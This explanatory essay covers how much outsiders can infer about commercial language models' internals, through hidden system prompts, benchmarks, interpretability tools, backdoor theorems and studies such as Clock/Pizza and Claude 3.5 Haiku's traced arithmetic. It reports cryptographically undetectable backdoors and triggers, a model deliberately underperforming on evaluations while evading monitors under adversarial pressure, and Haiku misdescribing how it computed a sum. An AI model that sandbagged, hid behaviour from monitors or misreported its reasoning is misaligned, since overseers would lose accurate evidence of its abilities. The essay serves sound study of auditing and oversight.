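# How Much Outsiders Can Learn About the Internals of Commercial Language Models

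## What a language model computes and what a commercial product shows

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the chat products of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are built around such models. The companies run the models on their own servers. Customers send text and get text back, while the companies keep the numbers that define the model and the numbers it computes to produce each reply. Outsiders therefore know these models mainly through their replies and their scores on standard tests. Regulators, researchers and business customers often have no other evidence. How much they can infer about the inner workings depends on what a model computes and how much of that computation a product shows.

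### From one token to the next

Nearly all commercial language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "The opposite of hot is" is about five tokens long. This section follows the last token, "is", because the model predicts the next token from that position.

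The model looks up "is" in a table that holds one list of numbers, an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. At this stage the list is identical for every "is" in every text. The list then passes through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from the earlier positions ("The", "opposite", "of", "hot"), and a feedforward step transforms the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the list number by number, so the values change but the length stays the same. After the last layer, the list at "is" contains enough information from "opposite" and "hot" for the model to favour "cold" as the next token.

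The numbers in that list are activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. The list as a whole is an activation vector, and its length is the model's hidden dimension. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final activation vector by a large matrix and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

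p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. If the logit for "cold" is 5 points higher than the logit for "warm", then "cold" is about 148 times as likely as "warm" at temperature 1 and about 12 times as likely at temperature 2. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

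Weights are the numbers, set during training, that define what the model computes. They make up the embedding table, the matrices inside each layer and the output matrix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the usual two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. In post-training, the developers tune it to follow instructions and match human preferences. After that, the weights stay the same for every user and prompt until the company changes the model, while the activations differ for every text.

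The looped transformer clearly shows the difference between weights and activations. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about model architectures, describes a small model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends its activations through the same 22 layers twice. The computation is 44 layers deep, but the model stores only 22 layers' worth of weights, and the activations differ between the two passes.

### The numbers for one published model

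Companies rarely publish the dimensions of their closed models, which outsiders can use only through a product or programming interface. The dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B are public because it is an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, run and inspect. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists 80 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 70 billion weights. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the embedding table takes up a little over a billion of the weights.

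Each of the 80 layers passes on a vector of 8,192 activations, which makes 655,360 activations for each token position. Inside each layer, the feedforward step also widens the vector to 28,672 numbers before narrowing it again, which adds about 2.3 million activations per position across the 80 layers.

The user of a chat product sees one token at each step. A token chosen from 128,000 conveys at most log2(128,000) bits, or just under 17. It usually conveys far less because text is predictable. If the model gives "cold" a probability of 99%, seeing "cold" conveys about 0.015 bits. A 500-token answer holds at most 8,500 bits, roughly a kilobyte, while the model computes about 328 million between-layer activations to produce it.

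| Quantity | Amount in Llama 3.1 70B | Fixed or computed afresh | What a chat user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 70 billion | fixed by training | nothing |
| Activations between layers | 655,360 per position | computed afresh | nothing |
| Logits | about 128,000 per position | computed afresh | nothing |
| Sampled token | one of about 128,000 | computed afresh | the token, at most 17 bits |

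The figure of 655,360 is best understood as a count of the places where an investigator with the weights can look and a customer cannot. It does not measure how much independent information the provider withholds, because many activations are redundant and anyone with the weights and the prompt can recompute all of them. The difference depends on access rather than on the model. If a company put Llama 3.1 70B behind a chat page without naming it, its users would get only the tokens.

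### What stands between the model and the user

Even the tokens do not come straight from the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial service wraps the model in other software, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the surrounding software produced a given behaviour. The paper calls this the credit assignment problem.

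Providers place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's first message. Most keep it secret, and Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few products whose provider publishes any part of it. Language models are very sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording, so two products with identical weights but different system prompts can behave quite differently.

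A product may also contain more than one model. According to a third-party summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that release combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each interaction based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request. Two questions entered in the same chat window could therefore be answered by different models.

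Many products can also search the web, run code or query a database. A model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so a correct sum on the screen may depend little on the model's weights.

Filters then screen inputs or outputs. Providers generally do not document these filters, although OpenAI has described some of the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors all external use of Astra with tools for behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI also trained the model so that its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of suspicious-looking prompts might therefore study a more cautious version of the product than ordinary customers use.

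Sampling is another hidden choice. The software can pick the most probable token every time, draw from the full distribution, or draw from a shortened list of likely candidates, and the choice affects the text. Michaelov and colleagues note that companies generally do not disclose which method their closed products use and that none of these products offers fully deterministic generation. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers even when the model has not changed. Over longer periods, the model itself may also change while keeping the same name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

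Most current models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, but the major providers do not show customers the original. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that the product omits this text by default on the company's recent models. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries of o3 and o4-mini's reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. OpenAI lets developers read the raw text from gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this for now.

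Even the raw text consists of sampled tokens, like any other output, and is not a record of the activations. Raschka observes that it is not guaranteed to describe faithfully everything that happens inside the model. A customer who reads the summary sees a second model's paraphrase of that text, which is two steps removed from the computation.

### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means being able to read, and usually alter, a model's weights, activations or gradients (a gradient measures how a small change in each number would change the result). Some arrangements fall in between, such as interfaces that return the probabilities of a few likely tokens along with the text.

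A company can give selected outsiders the white-box access its own staff have, under contract, while withholding the weights from everyone else for commercial and security reasons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should receive such access. They say most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products.

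Black-box access is enough for some purposes. One output is enough to show that a model can do something, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs. They also accept them for producing candidate solutions that somebody can check independently. Confidence is harder to measure with black-box access. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know the model's confidence in its first suggestion, and most methods of estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Without them, the doctor can ask the model for a percentage, but the percentage in the text has no guaranteed relationship to the probability in the output distribution.

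Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models altogether for studying the mechanisms inside a model. They consider open weights only sometimes sufficient, because explaining why a model came to work as it does may also require its training data or training code.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

Having the weights is not enough to understand a model. The 8,192 numbers in an activation vector have no labels, and an individual number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Researchers have developed several tools to help interpret them.

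A probe is a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from a model's activations. To find out whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher runs it on several thousand statements known to be true or false, saves the activation vector from a middle layer for each one, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's 8,192 numbers that separates the true cases from the false. If the sum also works on new statements, the information is present in that layer, though the model may not use it. The probe may also pick up something that correlated with truth in the training examples, such as sentence length or topic.

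Unlike a probe, which can find only what the researcher thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder learns its own set of features, often tens of thousands or more. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of these features. Training rewards it for reconstructing the original vector accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and name it, perhaps "legal language" or "errors in code". These names are interpretations and can be wrong. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so the features miss some of what the model computes.

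Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or removing one, while it runs. A common method is to average the activations over prompts that have some quality, such as politeness, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. Adding the difference to the activations should make replies more polite, and removing that direction should make them less polite. Steering provides evidence that a direction in the activations affects what the model does, which a probe alone cannot provide. Steering too strongly tends to produce garbled text, and a vector may change several behaviours together.

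All of these techniques need activations, so none of them works through a chat window.

### What a benchmark score measures

Outsiders who lack access to a model's activations often use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for marking the outputs. The score is the average mark, so if the rule gives output i a mark s_i, the score on n inputs is (s_1 + … + s_n) / n. This score describes the model's outputs on inputs and under conditions that someone chose.

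Those conditions affect scores more than a single published figure can show. MMLU is a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B, with the same weights, scores 83.6 when five example questions precede each item and 86.0 when there are no examples but the model may write a chain of thought first. In the same set of results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 89.9 to 89.1 with the five examples but trails it by 88.3 to 88.7 with a chain of thought and no examples.

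When a model is tested as an agent, its performance also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its actions. Raschka points out that developers tend to train a model with one main harness in mind. Testing every model with the same harness is fairer in one respect, but it may understate how well a model performs with the harness its developers trained it for.

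Safety scores are also averages of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that the company picked because its existing models were not yet handling them well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI ran these tests without the deployed product's safeguards, but its tests concerning users under 18 included the protections for that age group. Both sets of figures are useful, but neither measures how often the product goes wrong for ordinary customers. OpenAI also revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the original test.

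Even a careful, correctly configured benchmark leaves out hidden properties, which are facts about a model's weights or activations that ordinary use and standard tests do not reveal. For example, training can change a model's weights so that it writes insecure code whenever a rare string of characters, called a trigger, appears in a prompt. If no test question contains the trigger, the model can score exactly as well as one without this behavior.

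When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have computed the right one in its activations, or it may have computed it and then written something else. Both answers score zero. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors catching it. This result came from adversarial conditions and does not show that Astra underperforms deliberately when unprompted, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of inability.

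Outsiders also cannot tell from a benchmark score whether a model uses its weights more than once per token. A public dispute over this broke out in the days before Astra's release. Kahn (2026) recounts it in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* The technology publication The Information reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, and some safety researchers objected that the technique moves reasoning out of readable text and into activations. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to give details of the architecture later and stated that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed, because Pachocki's figure would fit a model with twice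 as many ordinary layers just as well. Astra's benchmark results could not settle the question, but Raschka notes that outsiders could have checked if the model's weights had been open.

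## Theory: why outputs do not determine internals

The dispute over Astra's architecture was not resolved because a looped model and a deeper ordinary one could have produced the same scores. Even with a network small enough to work through by hand, an outsider could know the output for every possible input and still be unable to determine the internals.

### Different weights, same function

Take a network that receives one number, x, and has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and applies a rule called ReLU, which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. The network multiplies each neuron's result by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products:

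f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 5 · ReLU(−x)

For x = 1, the first neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0, so the output is 6. For x = −1, the output is 5.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, only reorders the two terms in the formula, so no output changes. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves every output the same. For x = 1, that neuron now gives 20 instead of 2, but it still contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the output. The same holds for every x, because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). Someone who sees only outputs cannot tell the three networks apart, however many inputs they try.

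Changes of this kind are parameter symmetries, which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines as rules for altering the weights that leave the output the same for all inputs. Swapping works for any activation function, as long as all the neurons in the layer share it. Scaling works for ReLU but, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), fails for other common functions such as sigmoid and tanh. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orderings. For the 28,672 intermediate numbers in one feedforward step of Llama 3.1 70B, d! has about 115,000 digits. Attention layers have their own symmetries, and a network inherits the symmetries of all its parts, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains.

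These symmetries are fairly harmless, because an investigator with the weights would find the same two neurons in all three networks, in a different order or on a different scale. A third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero would be a more serious difference, because it could compute anything from x without affecting any output.

Two systems can also reach the same answers by different procedures. Suppose two programs add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each answer in a table of 10,000 entries, while the other adds digit by digit and carries. A tester could try all 10,000 pairs and get identical answers from both. The programs differ on 100 + 1, because the table has no entry for it, but a tester who stays within the original range won't see this difference.

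Outputs can still rule out some explanations of how a model works. Numbers below one million form a trillion ordered pairs, and a table of their sums needs about 21 trillion bits. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B holds about 1.1 trillion bits. If it answered a large random sample of these sums correctly, it could not be relying on a plain lookup table. The sample would not show which procedure the model used instead, and researchers have found trained networks that solve the same task with different algorithms.

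This reasoning requires test questions that were not in the model's training data. Michaelov and colleagues warn that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously confound results. They recommend using models with public training data where possible, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, because open weights alone do not solve this problem.

### What a clean test run proves

Nobody can test a language model on every input. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 possible prompts of just ten tokens. Testers have to work with a sample, and its size limits what they can conclude.

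Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers draw n conversations at random from the same population. The chance that all n are free of failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion similar conversations. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million requires three million clean tests.

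The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, so 3,000 slight variations on 30 prompts provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate conversations. It also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If an automatic grader misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean results support a bound no tighter than about 0.2%.

A more serious problem arises when real use differs from the tests. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in a language that the testers left out. The model could fail in all of them, making the overall failure rate ten times the supposed bound, and the tests would be just as likely to find no failures. The bound also no longer applies if the model detects a test and behaves differently, or if the provider later updates the model.

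If a model misbehaves only after a particular string of ten random tokens, ordinary users have almost no chance of typing it. The average failure rate is close to zero and the bound is correct, but it offers no protection against someone who knows the string and can use it every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of customer records. But a dishonest company could build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, secures approval, and then sell that knowledge to applicants.

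### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank sometimes cannot find the problem even with better tests. They define a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

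Their black-box theorem covers every training procedure. Someone who can only query the model cannot efficiently detect the backdoor, or find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Most practical cryptography depends on the same assumption, although, as Quanta Magazine points out, nobody has proved that any function now in use is one-way.

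An inspector with the weights may do better, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this mechanism from white-box inspection. Without the key, though, even that inspector cannot feasibly find an input that activates it.

For two kinds of network, they proved the stronger result that no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor, even with the weights, the architecture and the training data. Both kinds have a single hidden layer whose incoming weights the trainer draws at random, so training adjusts only the output weights. In one kind, the hidden neurons apply a cosine, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. In the other, the neurons apply ReLU, and the proof assumes that sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables, is hard. That assumption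 rests in turn on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network.

Such networks are very different from GPT-6 Astra. Developers of large models train all the layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors would survive that training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice-based backdoor. Although it is undetectable, a person without the key can efficiently manipulate the classifier even more effectively than the backdoor's owner can.

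Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that avoids this weakness. The first layer must have fixed random weights and compress the input, and later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a bounded range. Networks with and without the backdoor are then so similar statistically that an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently if standard lattice assumptions hold.

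| Inspector's access | Networks covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | any model | one-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data, with efficient computation | one hidden layer of cosine neurons | worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data, with efficient computation | one hidden layer of ReLU neurons | sparse PCA, or planted clique, is hard |
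| Weights, with unlimited computation | deep networks that meet the three conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues | none |

A standard language model does not meet those three conditions, because training adjusts its embedding table along with everything else. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss a 2024 extension of the white-box results to language models, but it uses a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models in that work must contain scrambled circuits. The black-box theorem therefore applies directly to commercial language models, while the white-box theorems are a warning about what may be possible. None of these theorems is evidence that any company has planted a backdoor.

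*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a more encouraging reply. It considers attackers who install a trigger only through the labels on tampered training examples, the usual method in experiments that plant backdoors in language models. If such training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When it was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

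Kaneko assumes a defender who has the weights and a representative set of examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A customer has no weights and usually no known triggers, and Kaneko treats obtaining such examples as a separate problem. The proof also does not refute the 2022 theorems, because the secret in those theorems does not enter through the labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. A provider could prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm with honestly generated random numbers, although this would take considerably more computation and works only if the customer can specify the algorithm in advance. Another option is to run the classifier on several slightly randomised copies of each input and average the results, which neutralises a backdoor that relies on changes smaller than the added noise. However, the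 accuracy guarantee assumes that similar inputs usually have similar correct answers. This is often false for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

In 2026 AI systems produced several results that bear on these assumptions. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) for n variables. That is below exponential but still far above polynomial, and the backdoor theorems of 2022 assume only that no polynomial-time attacks exist. A proof that P = NP would be much more damaging, because every one-way function could then be reversed efficiently. P versus NP was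 still unsolved when the same blog published *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) in November.

At the end of November, Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems, which one of its models had found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and works on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The cosine theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not undermine it.

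According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers had found separate cryptographic weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers. As of that date, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

Anthropic has also reported that one of its researchers used the company's Mythos Preview model to develop an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The black-box theorem uses digital signatures, but it works with any secure scheme, and secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist. The planted clique assumption has not been disproved either. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for finding hidden groups much smaller than the square root of the number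 of points.

### Which claims a closed model can support

Outsiders face obstacles even when the provider is entirely honest. Michaelov and colleagues (March 2026) group these obstacles into versioning, credit assignment and information restriction. Their paper concerns research whose findings should carry over to a model's future behaviour.

A product's name does not identify a fixed model. Providers have not always announced changes, and they do not always release them to all users at once. Even extra training data from similar sources can abruptly change a model's internal state. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the experiments on it, as has already happened with the two versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number comparison. A bound from 3,000 clean tests therefore applies only to the version the testers used, and they may not know how long it stayed in service. Providers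 could help by letting users select an exact version, keeping old versions available and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did.

Outsiders cannot reliably tell how much of a product's performance comes from the model and how much from the software around it (the credit assignment problem). A provider could help by offering the model without that software, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. If a provider only kept versions stable, researchers could compare whole products but could not determine why one did better.

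Information restriction means that a model's text output omits much of what a researcher needs. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the next word. Another word may be more probable than both, so the text may contain neither. The researcher could ask the model which word makes more sense, but that is a different task that tends to favour larger and more heavily tuned models. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gave users the full probability distribution over next tokens or the probability of a token they chose.

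Their conclusions depend on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do this at least once | yes | yes |
| This candidate solution is correct, and others can check it | yes | yes |
| The model performs at this level | only with stable versions | yes |
| Model A performs better than model B | only if researchers can also separate each model from its software | yes |
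| Behavioural tests explain how the model works | only if the missing information is also available | yes |
| This internal mechanism produces the behaviour | no | sometimes |

The middle rows set a strict standard, but a hospital choosing between two products this month can learn something useful by testing both on its own cases, even if the results will not hold next year. Michaelov and colleagues would probably not object to that, since they criticize treating such results as lasting knowledge of a model.

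### The objection that only behaviour matters

For some purposes, a model's internals are irrelevant as long as the product works. If two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, no user will notice. Michaelov and colleagues themselves recommend studying deployed products to learn how AI affects people, because those are the systems people use. A single harmful answer from a commercial chatbot also matters, whatever produced it.

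The objection is weaker when it treats observed behaviour as if it were all behaviour. The adding programs agreed on 10,000 questions and differed on the next one. A customer who needed sums above 99 would care which program they had bought, and could have found out by inspecting it before anything went wrong. Internals matter here because they are evidence about outputs that nobody has seen yet. This evidence can be incomplete, and the white-box theorems show that in some networks an efficient inspector could not find a backdoor even with the full weights.

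Internals also affect how further training changes a model. The two-neuron network and its copy with the rescaled neuron both output 6 for x = 1. To lower that output, a developer could apply one step of gradient descent, subtracting from each weight 0.01 times the amount the output would rise if that weight rose by 1. In the original, the first neuron's weights go from 2 and 3 to 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87. In the copy, they go from 20 and 0.3 to 19.997 and 0.1, and the output falls to 2.00. The second neuron is inactive for this input, so its weights do not change. Developers of large models use more elaborate update rules, which would give different figures, but models with identical outputs can still differ after the same training step.

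## Models with the same test scores and different inner workings

Training can produce networks that reach the same answers by different methods, even when nobody intends them to differ. A well-studied case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because counting starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add the numbers 0 to 58 in this way, returning to 0 after 58. Although there are only 3,481 possible questions, networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms, and the difference went well beyond the order or scale of their neurons.

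### Two ways to add on a clock face

Both main algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle, which the networks learned to do in their embeddings. On a 12-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 3 is at 90° and 10 is at 300°.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 10 and 3, the total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. To add the angles, a network must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which the attention step makes possible.

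The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, the midpoints for 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on the line from 15° to 195°. The network then determines which line the midpoint is on, which is like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This step requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

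Pizza has trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and their midpoints are hard to classify. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

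The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) equals 1, so Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair of inputs. Pizza's logit for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On the 12-hour clock, Pizza's logit is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. The correct answer still has the highest logit in both cases, so a user who sees only the answer gets "1" from either algorithm.

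### How the researchers told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared Model A, a network whose attention they held constant, with Model B, an ordinary one-layer transformer. They measured how much the correct logit varied among pairs the same distance apart, and divided this by its variation across all pairs. When this ratio, called the distance irrelevance, is low, distance explains most of the variation, as expected if the network uses Pizza. They also compared the gradients for the first and second inputs, because Pizza treats the two inputs symmetrically and Clock generally does not.

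| Measurement | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole network | 100% | 100% | answers |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | logits |
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.37% | 33.36% | gradients |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% | weights |

The researchers also cut the embeddings down to a single circle. Although the two models had the same score when intact, Model A's accuracy then fell to zero for pairs at certain distances, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on distance.

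An outsider could calculate distance irrelevance without the weights if the interface returned every logit. But Zhong and colleagues already had formulas for both algorithms and knew which pattern would distinguish them. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate algorithms for most of what a commercial model does. Even for modular addition, the list is incomplete. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy passed the researchers' test for circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves most of those solutions unexplained.

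Small design choices determined which algorithm the networks learned. When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored attention to networks that lacked it, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Two companies could therefore train models on the same task, reach the same score and end up with different mechanisms because of settings that neither publishes.

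The algorithms can look more or less different depending on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined the same Pizza network and argues that it shares a more abstract algorithm with Clock networks, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 19 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and 2 when divided by 5. In the Pizza network, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about 3.9 apart, other groups favour other spacings, and together they single out one answer. The Clock network works the same way. This is a good reason not to treat every internal difference as important, but the networks are not interchangeable, since they still fail on different inputs when somebody removes a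 circle. Finding what the two had in common also required access to the neurons.

### Tracing 36 + 59 in a commercial model

Researchers can retrain a toy network thousands of times and test it on every input. Commercial models are far harder to study, even for the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

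*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these strategies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the model's feedforward steps, which works much like a sparse autoencoder and has 30 million features across all the layers. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the output. They removed the minor connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

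Given "36+59=", the model answers 95. The graph contains two main paths to that answer:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers in the region of 36 and of 59 activate features for a total of roughly 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one that behaves like an entry in an addition table and indicates a sum ending in 5.
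3. Later features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but it does not match the computation the researchers traced. Training rewards a model for correct sums and for text that resembles human explanations, but neither reward requires the explanation to describe how the model computed the sum. A customer who asked Haiku to explain itself would have received a clear and plausible description of a method it had not used.

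The graph describes the substitute, though, and may not match Haiku itself. To check such graphs, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. In one of their simplest examples, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

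That last result is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because a memorised link from "Dallas" straight to "Austin" would not produce Sacramento. The graph also showed a direct link of that kind operating alongside the two-step route, so a model can use more than one method on a single prompt.

Some of the other checks are weaker. The procedure holds activations in earlier layers at chosen values, so certain effects on features will match the graph whether or not the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

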